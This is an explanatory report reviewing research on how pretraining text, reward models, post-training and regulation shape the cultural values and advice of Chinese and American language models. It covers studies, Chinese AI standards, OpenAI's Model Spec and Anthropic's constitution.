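A large share of English text can affect Chinese answers only if the model connects the two languages internally. A language model processes text in layers, and researchers can convert the numbers in a middle layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) applied this method to Llama 2 and found that when the model was predicting a word in another language, its middle layers were closer to the English equivalent. Only the layers near the end favored the word in the intended language.

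The researchers concluded that Llama 2 works with concepts that lean towards English, rather than with English words themselves. The detour through English was weaker for Chinese. In one task, the Chinese word became probable no later than the English one, perhaps because the researchers had chosen Chinese words that each had their own token. They left open whether the lean towards English affects a model's behavior.

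Later work complicated this account. In January 2025, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* reported that models use the same internal features for grammatical ideas, such as singular and plural, in very different languages. A month later, *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* found a stronger role for English in models trained mostly on it. The researchers changed a model's internal numbers to steer its output towards a topic, which worked better when they derived the changes from English text, even if the model was writing in another language.

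The mix of languages in a model's training data appears to affect which languages it uses internally. *Lost in Multilinguality* (April 2025) asked Llama 2 and the multilingual model BLOOM factual questions in Chinese. English dominated Llama 2's middle and upper layers, while BLOOM's held a mixture of English, French, Spanish and German. Both are old models from outside China. A Chinese model trained on far more Chinese text might rely less on English, or might show Chinese habits in its English answers.

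These experiments concern single words, grammar and facts. A model could use the same internal concept of a manager in both languages and still have learned different replies to a complaint about a manager. Won and Hu found that eight models recommended confrontation less often in East Asian languages than in English, which suggests that models don't pool everything they read. In the invented example, their rate for the private word would fall between 30 percent (fully separate) and 36 percent (fully pooled) in one language, and between 60 percent (fully separate) and 36 percent (fully pooled) in the other.

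### Changing only the source of the Chinese text

The most direct test would train several models identically except for where their text came from. Training large models from scratch is too expensive for most researchers, but Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, came close. They took a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, which had seen little Chinese, and gave copies of it further pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

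- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date
- a random sample of Chinese pages from CulturaX, an open dataset built largely from Common Crawl

Every copy then received the same standard post-training in English. The researchers asked each one 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared its answers with those of the model before the extra pretraining.

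All three sets of added text made the model's Chinese answers more favourable to the government, and the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country, while the copy trained on ordinary web pages still called it autocratic. All the added text was in Chinese, so the language alone can't explain the difference between the copies, and the source of the text must have changed the answers. Post-training in English did not erase the effect.

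The scripted news also changed answers in other languages, including English. The effect was largest in writing systems that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese and traditional Chinese.

American companies' models show a similar pattern, which they can pick up from Chinese sources. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and English, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for questions that weren't about China. The raters saw both answers in the same language, so they couldn't simply be reacting to Chinese text.

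Forum advice about bosses and parents probably influences models less than government scripts do, and its influence is probably harder to detect. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that is rare in the training data and used mainly in one country. Government scripts meet these conditions well, but people on advice forums contradict one another and use their own words.

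State media is also concentrated in political text. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX shared long passages with state media. The share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, but was near the overall figure for pages about football and the weather. This gives little reason to think state media shapes a model's advice about family conflict, such as how to deal with an intrusive mother-in-law.

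*The Echoes of Multilinguality* studied values more broadly. It continued the pretraining of small multilingual models on 2,000 or 10,000 more sentences from different languages and kinds of source, then measured how their answers to survey questions changed. But even before this training, the models matched human values poorly and agreed with one another on only about 80 percent of the questions. Changes in such unreliable answers may not reflect a change in culture.

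None of these experiments measured advice. The WeLM experiment varied the share of English in the pretraining data but tested translation and comprehension. A suitable experiment would train identical base models on equal amounts of either Chinese or American advice, with each set translated into the other language, and then ask each model what the junior employee should do.

### Whether a base model's values survive later training

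A habit from pretraining matters to users only if it survives post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such habits survive in reward models, which score answers during post-training so that the assistant learns to give the ones that score well. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on pairs of answers labelled to show which is better.

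The researchers first examined ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 series. Each model scored one-word answers to 54 questions. Half were versions of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and the other half asked for the worst thing. The answers came from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. One covers agency (individual goals such as freedom and success) and communion (relationships such as love, family and friendship). The other covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

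For the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the worst thing, as expected if they reflect values. They were moderate in size (d = 0.40 to 0.43). On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five about communion and none about agency. The top ten for a Llama-based model still included more words about communion (3.67 on average) than about agency (2.33).

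The results for authority, the value closest to hierarchy, are harder to interpret. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher both as the greatest thing and as the worst thing, so they may give such words higher scores whatever the question. Gemma-based models did the same with loyalty and sanctity words.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the preference for agency or communion in the underlying language models. They compared the probabilities that small versions of Gemma and Llama gave to the same words. They found the same split in both the base models and the finished assistants, so the difference must have started in pretraining.

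To find the largest differences between the finished assistants without choosing words in advance, the researchers scored every word the two models shared:

score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma gives the word as its answer, and q is Llama's. The first part stops words that neither model would use from dominating the list, and the second measures how much more Llama favours the word. For example, a word with probabilities of 0.1 in Gemma and 0.5 in Llama scores 0.3 × 1.61 = 0.48. A word with probabilities of 0.000001 and 0.0001 has a larger ratio but scores only about 0.0002. Among answers for the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma assistants, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

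Finally, the researchers trained their own reward models from the small Llama and Gemma assistants, using the same settings and preference data. With about 77,000 labelled pairs of answers, the gap narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap was smaller with more data, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome most of it.

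That number isn't a general threshold. Another team's two reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team used a method designed to preserve more of the original language model. The experiment also covered only agency and communion, and other values might need more data or less.

An extra test included one Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. The reward model built from it preferred communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the Llama-based model remained even after training on 106,000 pairs. This is weak evidence of Chinese collectivism, because the test involved one small Qwen model and one question in English, and loving one's friends is different from putting a group's wishes before one's own. When the researchers ranked the whole vocabulary instead of only the dictionary words, the top answers after training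 on the 77,000 pairs included "Create", "Learning", "help" and a fragment of the legal term "merchantability".

The study shows that two companies could train on the same human preferences and still end up with models that favour different values, though it did not compare Chinese and Western culture. A Chinese company that hired only Chinese graders might not fully override what its base model had learned from English text. It is unclear from this result which text caused the difference between Gemma and Llama, because their developers also made different choices about design and filtering. Both developers are American, so a gap of this size between one Chinese model and one American model would not be enough to show that national culture caused it.

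## What post-training contributes

Christian and colleagues showed that a preference from pretraining can survive post-training, but they did not show how much post-training changes such preferences. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) compared small open base models with the assistants made from them, using situations similar to the product launch meeting.

### Following the norm or the person

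The PACT test sets a local norm against one person's preference. For example, a user who values honesty might ask whether to correct a coworker publicly in a place where people expect indirect feedback. The model must follow the norm or allow the preference, and can't suggest a compromise.

The norms came from two existing collections. NormAd-ETI has short etiquette stories from 75 countries, and CultureAtlas uses Wikipedia to describe everyday customs in 149. For each norm, GPT-4o wrote a plausible preference that conflicts with it. For example, guests in India usually wait for the host, but a guest might want to eat while the food is hot. The researchers then varied the ages, genders and countries of the two people involved, which produced 318,720 items. They also varied which of the two wanted to depart from the norm.

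The table shows how often each assistant allowed the preference.

| Model | Developer's country | CultureAtlas | NormAd-ETI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | United States | 34.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | United States | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | China | 23.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | China | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | United States | 3.2% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | France | 0.8% | 0.6% |

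Borah and colleagues classify Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral as norm-following, Llama and GPT as permissive, and OLMo as mixed. These groups divide neatly between China and the United States only if Mistral and OLMo are left out. Mistral's developer is French, and its model almost never let a preference override a norm. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, was stricter than either Chinese model on the CultureAtlas items. The rate at which DeepSeek let preferences override norms differed by more than 20 points between the two collections, so its place in the ranking depends heavily on which situations the researchers used.

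The percentages are also uncertain. Another table in the same article puts Llama's rate at 74 to 78 percent and GPT's at about 37 percent rather than 28. Llama and GPT have the highest rates in every version.

All the open models in the table are small, and DeepSeek 7B Chat is much older than the DeepSeek models people use now. The gap between Llama and Qwen narrowed from about 21 points to 12 in larger versions. Llama's average rate fell from 33.7 percent at 8 billion parameters to 29.0 percent at 70 billion, while Qwen's rose from 13.1 percent at 4 billion to 16.7 percent at 30 billion.

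A model that always follows the norm in this test respects local custom, whatever the custom is. That isn't the same as deferring to a boss or putting the group first. The American norms include tipping 15 to 20 percent, for example, and the Finnish ones include entering a host's sauna without a swimsuit. The models treated customs as more binding in East and South Asian settings, where they allowed preferences less often than in Western and Latin American ones. A user who mentions being in China may therefore get more conformist advice from any of the models.

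### Before and after tuning

Tuning moved the models in different directions. Llama (American) became much more willing to allow preferences and Qwen (Chinese) slightly more willing, while DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French) moved towards the norm, Mistral more than DeepSeek. If Chinese post-training taught deference to custom, Qwen should have moved towards the norm too.

Borah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the developers' descriptions of their models. Meta says it used human feedback to make Llama helpful and safe, which could teach a model to take a user's wishes seriously. Mistral and DeepSeek mention little beyond training on instructions. The researchers call this evidence correlational, and it is weak because developers rarely say in such descriptions what the graders rewarded.

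The comparison itself is also a problem, because a base model may not be answering the question. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave multiple-choice opinion questions to three base models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Each model picked the first option about 95 percent of the time or more, whatever that option was.

Borah and colleagues shuffled their options, so a base model that always picked the first would appear to allow the preference half the time. If the tuned version allowed it less often than that, tuning would seem to have pushed the model towards the norm. This could explain DeepSeek's and Mistral's shifts. It could also explain Llama's rise, if its tuned rate is really the 74 to 78 percent in one table. Qwen's small shift is the hardest to explain this way, because the tuned version allowed the preference at most about 20 percent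 of the time and the base version did so even less often.

The same doubt applies to Rozado's well-known finding, cited by Czolgowski and Iyasele, that chat models lean left on political tests while their base versions are comparatively neutral. A base model that chose answers by their position in the list could score near the middle of a political scale without having learned moderate views.

*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) trained the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on World Values Survey answers from one culture at a time. The base model then did better on other cultural tests, while the tuned one did worse. But both versions also gave fewer invalid answers after the training, so the base model's gain may come more from better instruction-following than from a better grasp of any culture.

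### A narrower range of answers

Post-training can also reduce how much a model's answers vary. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with three successive stages of Tulu 3, an assistant built from it. Each version answered six World Values Survey questions in the role of many respondents from 12 countries. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of real respondents' answers to the same question in the same country, so a ratio of 1 means the simulated answers varied as much as the real ones.

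The base model's answers were somewhat too varied, with a score of 1.22. The score fell to 0.59 after the first stage of post-training and finished at 0.60. The share of respondents whose exact answer the model predicted rose by less than one percentage point. Some of the base model's variety was probably noise, since its average error was larger, but its overall distribution of answers was closer to real people's.

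This fits part of Hu and colleagues' idea that post-training makes assistants more uniform, but it concerns variety among simulated people. A model that makes all Nigerians sound alike could still give different default advice from another company's model.

### What people chose in the same situations

Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in five countries what they would do themselves in 63 of the situations and what most people would consider appropriate. The table shows how often they chose the personal preference over the norm.

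| Participants' country | What I would do | What is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% |

The Americans were no more likely than the Indians to put their own preference first, and much less likely than the Brazilians. They also expected others to accept more departures from the norm than they would make themselves. The researchers suggest that some people do the polite thing even when they don't think it's required. A model can therefore follow norms most of the time without being un-American. People agreed with one another least about situations set in their own country, perhaps because they knew the exceptions to its norms.

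The models were poor at predicting which situations people find debatable. The researchers had each model answer as people of various backgrounds and checked whether its answers varied most on the situations that divided the participants. The highest correlation was only 0.24, for GPT. The study included nobody from China, so it can't show whether Qwen and DeepSeek are close to Chinese opinion.

The ranking of the models also changed. When the models answered the participants' questions, Llama and GPT chose the norm more often than people did, although they had been the most permissive in the main test. OLMo chose the preference far more often than people did, and Mistral's choices were among the closest to people's. Because the ranking shifts this much with the wording, it doesn't reliably predict what any of these models would tell the junior employee.

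### Which stage sets a model's position

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant doesn't show when during post-training the model's positions changed. To find out, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of their models throughout the process. They started with base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, each in two sizes between 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of answers with the better one marked (preference optimisation).

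At each point, the model wrote five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers averaged these probabilities by topic and calculated two measures:

- Drift magnitude is the change in a probability between the start and the end of a stage.
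- Drift time is the share of the stage that passes before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest point.

During supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, a magnitude of 0.38. The share came close to its peak after 9 percent of the training steps, a time of 0.09.

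Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a model, had a different effect. Support for immigration rose by 15 points, while the share of neutral answers hardly changed. The training examples explain the difference, since about 72 percent of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the models picked up these positions as a side effect.

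Qwen also became largely neutral after training on WildChat's conversations with ChatGPT. A Chinese company that trained its assistant on ChatGPT's answers could therefore give it some of ChatGPT's habits, whatever the base model had learned from Chinese text. The experiment doesn't show that any company did so.

Preference optimisation usually changed much less. The researchers tried three methods on two widely used sets of answer pairs and concluded that such training rarely realigns a model's values. That conclusion fits the abortion results but is less accurate for climate change, where one method raised support by 20 points and another by 27. Both changes are larger than Alpaca's effect on answers about immigration.

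The effects were mostly small because the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs took much the same position and differed in length, tone or style. When Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write 9,453 pairs, each with one supportive and one opposing answer, the effect depended on the training method. Rewarding the supportive answers raised the small Llama's support for immigration by 53 points with DPO, which trains the model directly on the pairs. Support didn't change with PPO, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point.

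The graders' nationality can matter only if the answers they compare give different advice. If both answers tell a junior employee to speak to the manager privately, graders in Beijing and Boston can choose between them only on how well they are written.

### Training on controlled mixtures of opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues controlled the opinions in the training examples more precisely. They used American survey questions whose most common answer differed between two groups, comparing Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison they built 11 training sets, raising the share of answers from one group from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on these sets, using supervised fine-tuning alone or followed by other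 methods.

Their agreement score is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's answer, divided by the number on which it gives either group's answer. Suppose 70 percent of the training answers are Democratic, and the trained model gives the Democratic answer on 85 questions, the Republican answer on 13 and neither on 2. The score is 85 / (85 + 13) = 0.87. This is 0.17 higher than the Democratic share of the training answers, and the researchers call this increase amplification.

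All three models amplified the imbalance on questions that the training had covered in different words. For the political parties, the amplification averaged about 0.12. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their scores stayed much closer to the mixture in the training data.

The researchers kept half of the questions out of the training, so the results on those questions show how far the effects spread. The table gives the average distance of the agreement score from 0.5, in points. A model that reproduced every mixture exactly would have an average distance of 27 points.

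| Groups compared | Llama, covered | Llama, not covered | Qwen, covered | Qwen, not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 35.5 | 18.8 | 35.4 | 19.2 |
| Education | 37.3 | 9.2 | 29.5 | 9.1 |
| Religion | 36.1 | 19.7 | 35.4 | 20.0 |

On party and religion, a little over half of the lean carried over to new questions. On education, only a quarter to a third did, perhaps because the views associated with education are less coherent as a set. The true spread is probably somewhat smaller. Even after training on an evenly balanced set, Llama scored 0.63 and Qwen 0.36 on the new religious questions, so some of the distance does not come from the training mixture.

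A lean was sometimes hard to remove. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of answers from both sides rebalanced every model. With DPO, a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of answers opposing its lean, and after some sequences of training methods, no mixture restored balance. A company that builds its assistant on another company's tuned model may therefore keep part of the original lean, even if its own training data is balanced.

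The preferences also spread through data that had nothing to do with opinions. Liu and colleagues had Llama models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, one of them school mathematics, and then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they report, the smaller models' leanings differed in the same direction as their teachers', although the effect was weakest for Qwen. A Chinese model trained on an American model's mathematics solutions might also pick up some of the American model's values, but the teachers in this experiment had unusually strong leanings.

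### What this implies for Chinese and American models

The two experiments show that modest amounts of post-training data can change the positions a model takes, and that a Chinese base model responds to this training much as an American one does. Alibaba's and Meta's assistants could therefore sound alike despite different pretraining text if the companies trained them on similar example answers, or disagree despite similar pretraining if the examples were very different. However, neither experiment compares Chinese with Western culture. Their topics are mostly matters of American public debate, and a position on immigration is very different from advice about a boss.

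This makes post-training a plausible reason why Chinese models lean American. Haslett and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness explains why the models they tested rated care highly, but they tested only models that had already been post-trained.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would compare two assistants trained from the same base model. Chinese annotators would write the example answers and choose between candidate answers for one assistant, and American annotators would do the same for the other. The questions, candidate answers, instructions and training settings would be identical. Both assistants would then advise the junior employee in English and in Chinese, and the prompts would not name a country.

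If the Chinese group of annotators worked only in Chinese, its assistant would learn from Chinese text as well as from Chinese judgement. The researchers could translate both groups' answers and choices, so that each assistant trained on the same mixture of languages. Repeating the experiment with a Chinese and an American base model would show whether the annotators have the same effect on both.

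The experiment also needs a measure of how far two assistants differ by chance. Researchers could split the American annotators at random and train an assistant on each half. Suppose those two assistants recommend speaking privately in 35 and 43 percent of their answers. A gap of 10 points between the Chinese and American assistants could then easily be due to chance, but a gap of 30 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

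Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* that people rarely choose a chatbot answer because of its values. In conversations about values or controversial subjects, only 11.4 percent of people's written reasons for preferring one answer to another mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness and 29.5 percent factual accuracy. Ordinary ratings from Chinese and American annotators might therefore produce nearly identical assistants even if the two groups held very different values. To reveal such differences, the candidate answers should match in length, tone and quality and differ only in what they advise.

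Annotators need to be chosen by more than nationality. Yao and colleagues recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and found that demographic groups within a country differed almost as much on a values questionnaire as the countries did, so a few dozen students from Shanghai could not represent China. People's own priorities also differed from what they thought their community expected, so the instructions would have to specify which of the two to report. Researchers could not simply pick annotators by their questionnaire scores either, because the scores predicted which of two values a person would put first in a concrete situation only about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

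Some of the material for such an experiment already exists. Participants in Yao and colleagues' study wrote answers to more than 6,000 questions on subjects such as family and work, after ranking the values that mattered in each situation. A matching set from Americans would complete the example answers needed for both assistants.

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) came close to running the training half of the experiment. Native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rated answers to questions about their own cultures, and the researchers used the best and worst answers to tune four small models. The table shows the models' average scores on the Chinese questions before and after tuning, on a scale of 1 to 10.

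| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 | 7.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 | 6.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 | 4.88 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 | 3.61 |

The training set had only 1,513 Chinese questions, so a small number of local judgements can make a difference, at least for Llama. But the study had no American annotators for comparison, and two people did most of the Chinese rating. The study also measured how well a model answers questions about Chinese culture, including its proverbs and everyday customs, so Llama could have improved by learning more about China without changing the advice it gives to someone who hasn't mentioned a country.

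Training on a culture's text does not replace using its people's choices. Nguyen and Ahmad tested AceGPT-7B, which its developers had tuned on Arabic text to represent Arabic-speaking culture, and found no movement towards Arab survey values. The model answered too few of the English questions to be placed properly on their map, so the result may reflect the survey more than the tuning.

A university laboratory could run the full experiment, since Guo's and Bhatia's teams both worked with models of 9 billion parameters or fewer. If the assistants tuned by Chinese annotators recommended the private word more often on both base models, the annotators' judgement would be enough to create a cultural difference. If they didn't, the annotators' nationality would probably not explain differences between finished models, and the written rules that companies and governments impose would deserve more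 attention.

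## What governments and developers tell the models to value

Chinese regulators and American developers have both written down how they want chatbots to behave. The Chinese rules bind companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. They deal mainly with politics and illegal content, and don't address questions such as whether a junior employee should correct a manager in a meeting. OpenAI and Anthropic write their own guidelines, which are more relevant to this report because they cover how a model should treat a person who has a decision to make.

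### From twelve values to test questions

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require companies to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values", twelve values that the Communist Party announced in 2012.

| Level | Values | Possible bearing on personal advice |
|---|---|---|
| The nation | Prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony | Harmony could favour a private word over a public correction |
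| Society | Freedom, equality, justice, rule of law | Equality could favour letting a junior correct a senior, and freedom could favour choosing one's own career |
| The individual | Patriotism, dedication, integrity, friendship | Dedication to work and integrity could favour reporting the missing safety tests, and friendship could favour doing it kindly |

A developer who took all twelve values seriously could defend giving the junior employee either answer. Harmony is on the list as a goal for the whole country, so applying it to two colleagues stretches its meaning. The list includes neither filial piety nor obedience to superiors.

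The same article of the Measures requires companies to respect social morality, a broader term that could easily include looking after one's parents. A company might therefore train its model to speak well of family duty. But general phrases like these gave companies no benchmark, and regulators need something they can test. Some months later, the regulator's technical standards group issued a document on how to test training data and answers for illegal content (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*).

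A fuller national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. In it, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China list 31 risks. Eight of these define what it means to violate the core socialist values:

- inciting subversion of the state
- endangering national security or harming the country's image
- separatism, or undermining social stability
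- terrorism and extremism
- ethnic hatred
- violence and pornography
- false and harmful information
- anything else the law prohibits

A model could tell the junior employee to interrupt the manager in front of everyone without touching on any of the eight. The definition no longer includes harmony between colleagues, dedication or friendship.

At least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The suggested test uses at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks that concern core values or discrimination and at least 20 for each of the others. Another 500 questions check that the model refuses when it should, and 500 more check that it does not refuse harmless questions about subjects such as Chinese customs, history, gender, age and occupation. The model must answer everything except obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain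 illegal content. Refusing to discuss a quarrel with one's mother would therefore break the standard, but no test covers what advice the model should then give.

Some requirements could still affect personal advice indirectly. Companies must sample each source of training data, which can be an entire web domain, and reject the whole source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. If 6 percent of the posts on an overseas Chinese-language forum break the political rules, the company must also discard the other 94 percent, including any posts about work and family. More of the advice in the training data would then come from forums inside mainland China, where moderators have already deleted posts that break those rules.

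The discrimination rules, by contrast, could make a Chinese model less hierarchical, if they affect its advice at all. They cover sex, age and occupation, so a model might fail the test if it told a wife to give up her career because she is a woman, or an employee to keep quiet because he is young. It is uncertain how strictly companies follow the standard. The Georgetown University centre that published the English translation considers it unclear how far regulators can enforce the more demanding parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

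### Rules for AI companions

The Chinese rules most relevant to family and friendship cover AI companions and took effect on 15 July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not cater to users so excessively that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Providers also may not design a service to replace real social contact, or manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm them. Training data must comply with the core socialist values.

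A woman might tell a companion app every night that her mother is unbearable, and the app might always agree. If she then stops speaking to her mother, the regulator could ask whether the app contributed. The company's safest course is to train the app to suggest patience or a calm conversation. A researcher might score that advice as collectivist, although the company was only avoiding trouble with the regulator. The same rule could also make the app more direct with the woman, since telling her that she had been unfair to her mother is the opposite of catering to her.

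The rule's scope is less clear. Singer and Sheehan warned that the draft's definition could include nearly every public chatbot. The final version excludes knowledge questions, work assistants and customer service, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. The junior employee's single question about a meeting probably falls outside the rule. A general chatbot that someone has confided in for months is harder to classify.

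In *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value embedding and procedural defence"), Xin (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. Xin argues that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide what kind of relationship to have with it, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and protects their place in a network of real relationships.

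This is a difference between lawmakers, though it sounds like the contrast between individualism and collectivism. AI companions built under the two sets of laws might still give the same advice about the mother. The laws also overlap. Singer and Sheehan point out that both China and California require reminders to take a break, after two hours in China and three in California.

### The user's own choice in American guidelines

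The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It announced them in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

Two of these values apply directly to personal advice. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", and care includes "following relevant social and professional norms". For the junior employee, the first suggests explaining the options and leaving the decision to him, and the second suggests taking his workplace's customs into account.

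When a user asks how to disagree with his boss, the relevant norms depend on where he works. OpenAI has added guidance to its Model Spec on using the conversation, stored memories and other context to understand what a user wants. If he describes an office in Shenzhen where nobody contradicts the boss, a model could follow the Spec and suggest raising the disagreement privately. If he names no place, the model has to guess or give general advice.

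OpenAI emphasized the user's own choice before this update. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, said the company wanted models to "empower users to make their own best decisions". *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that models should follow instructions instead of the company's own view of what is good for society because "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom".

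A rule like this can produce individualist advice even if nobody intends it to. For example, an eldest child might have a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. One possible answer is to ask what the child most wants, list ways to support the parents from a distance and end by saying that the decision is the child's. Another is to suggest that the whole family decide together what it can manage.

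A grader who must reward answers that help users choose for themselves will probably prefer the first answer, so training will make such answers more common. Venkata's judges would probably score it as more individualist because it treats a family decision as one person's. Training can have this effect without anyone considering whether American or Chinese families should be the standard.

The effect depends on the user saying little. If the child writes that the family always decides such things together, the second answer is more faithful to the user's intent. Respecting a choice also doesn't mean recommending a selfish one, since a model can help someone decide for themselves and then help them plan a life near their parents. The rule therefore explains individualist defaults better than it explains individualist advice to users who have said what they value.

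Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term wellbeing. It also wants Claude to be wary of flattening the world's cultural diversity. These principles could lead to the same default as OpenAI's, and the same willingness to adapt once a user describes their family.

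The constitution sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people follow. Claude should not tell even a white lie, such as claiming to like a disappointing present. In many Chinese and American families, that lie is ordinary politeness and protects the giver's face. But the standard applies to what Claude itself asserts, so Claude can still help a user write a tactful message to a relative. OpenAI's honesty value, as Newsroom America summarises it, similarly concerns whether the model is truthful about what it knows and does. Neither rule implies that the employee should be blunt with the manager, although training a model to be frank with users might make it recommend frankness more often.

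The October update cannot explain the results of the studies described earlier, because those studies tested only GPT models that OpenAI had released before the update. Even newer models may not follow the update closely. Phoenix New Media's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, relays OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

The change may also be small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them philosophically and practically similar. He complains that in many of the new examples, several principles already support the same answer, so the examples give little guidance on difficult cases. The meeting problem is one of those difficult cases, because agency, care and workplace norms can each support a different answer.

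### What Chinese developers publish

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have no well-known equivalent of the Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, but they should have something similar internally. The 2023 Measures require companies to write clear and specific rules for the people who label training data, and to explain those rules to inspectors when asked. The national standard calls for separate rules for safety labels and for labels that teach a model to do particular tasks. The rules for task labels would reveal more about workplace advice, because they guide the examples a model learns from on ordinary subjects.

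Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard, though Moonshot did not. It mostly lists things to prevent, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic also describe what a good answer should do. Comparing only the published documents would therefore make Chinese developers look more concerned with politics and less concerned with users than they may be in practice. Their unpublished labelling rules could, for example, include guidance on respecting users' choices.

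### Where the content rules change answers

Two audits from 2025 show how the Chinese rules affect political answers. In *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, Zhang (2025) asked three Chinese chatbots (DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu's Ernie) and two American ones (ChatGPT and Claude) the same questions about dissent, territory, censorship and relations with the United States. The table gives a few of the results.

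| Question | Chinese chatbots | American chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| How many people died in the Tiananmen Square protest | All refused | Both gave a range of estimates |
| Whether Taiwan has a president | DeepSeek declined, while Doubao and Ernie treated Taiwan as part of China | Both named Lai Ching-te |
| Whether governments could misuse surveillance cameras for political control | All stressed the benefits | ChatGPT warned of repression |
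| How US–China trade agreements have helped global stability | DeepSeek and Ernie gave benefits and drawbacks, while Doubao was positive | ChatGPT gave benefits and drawbacks |

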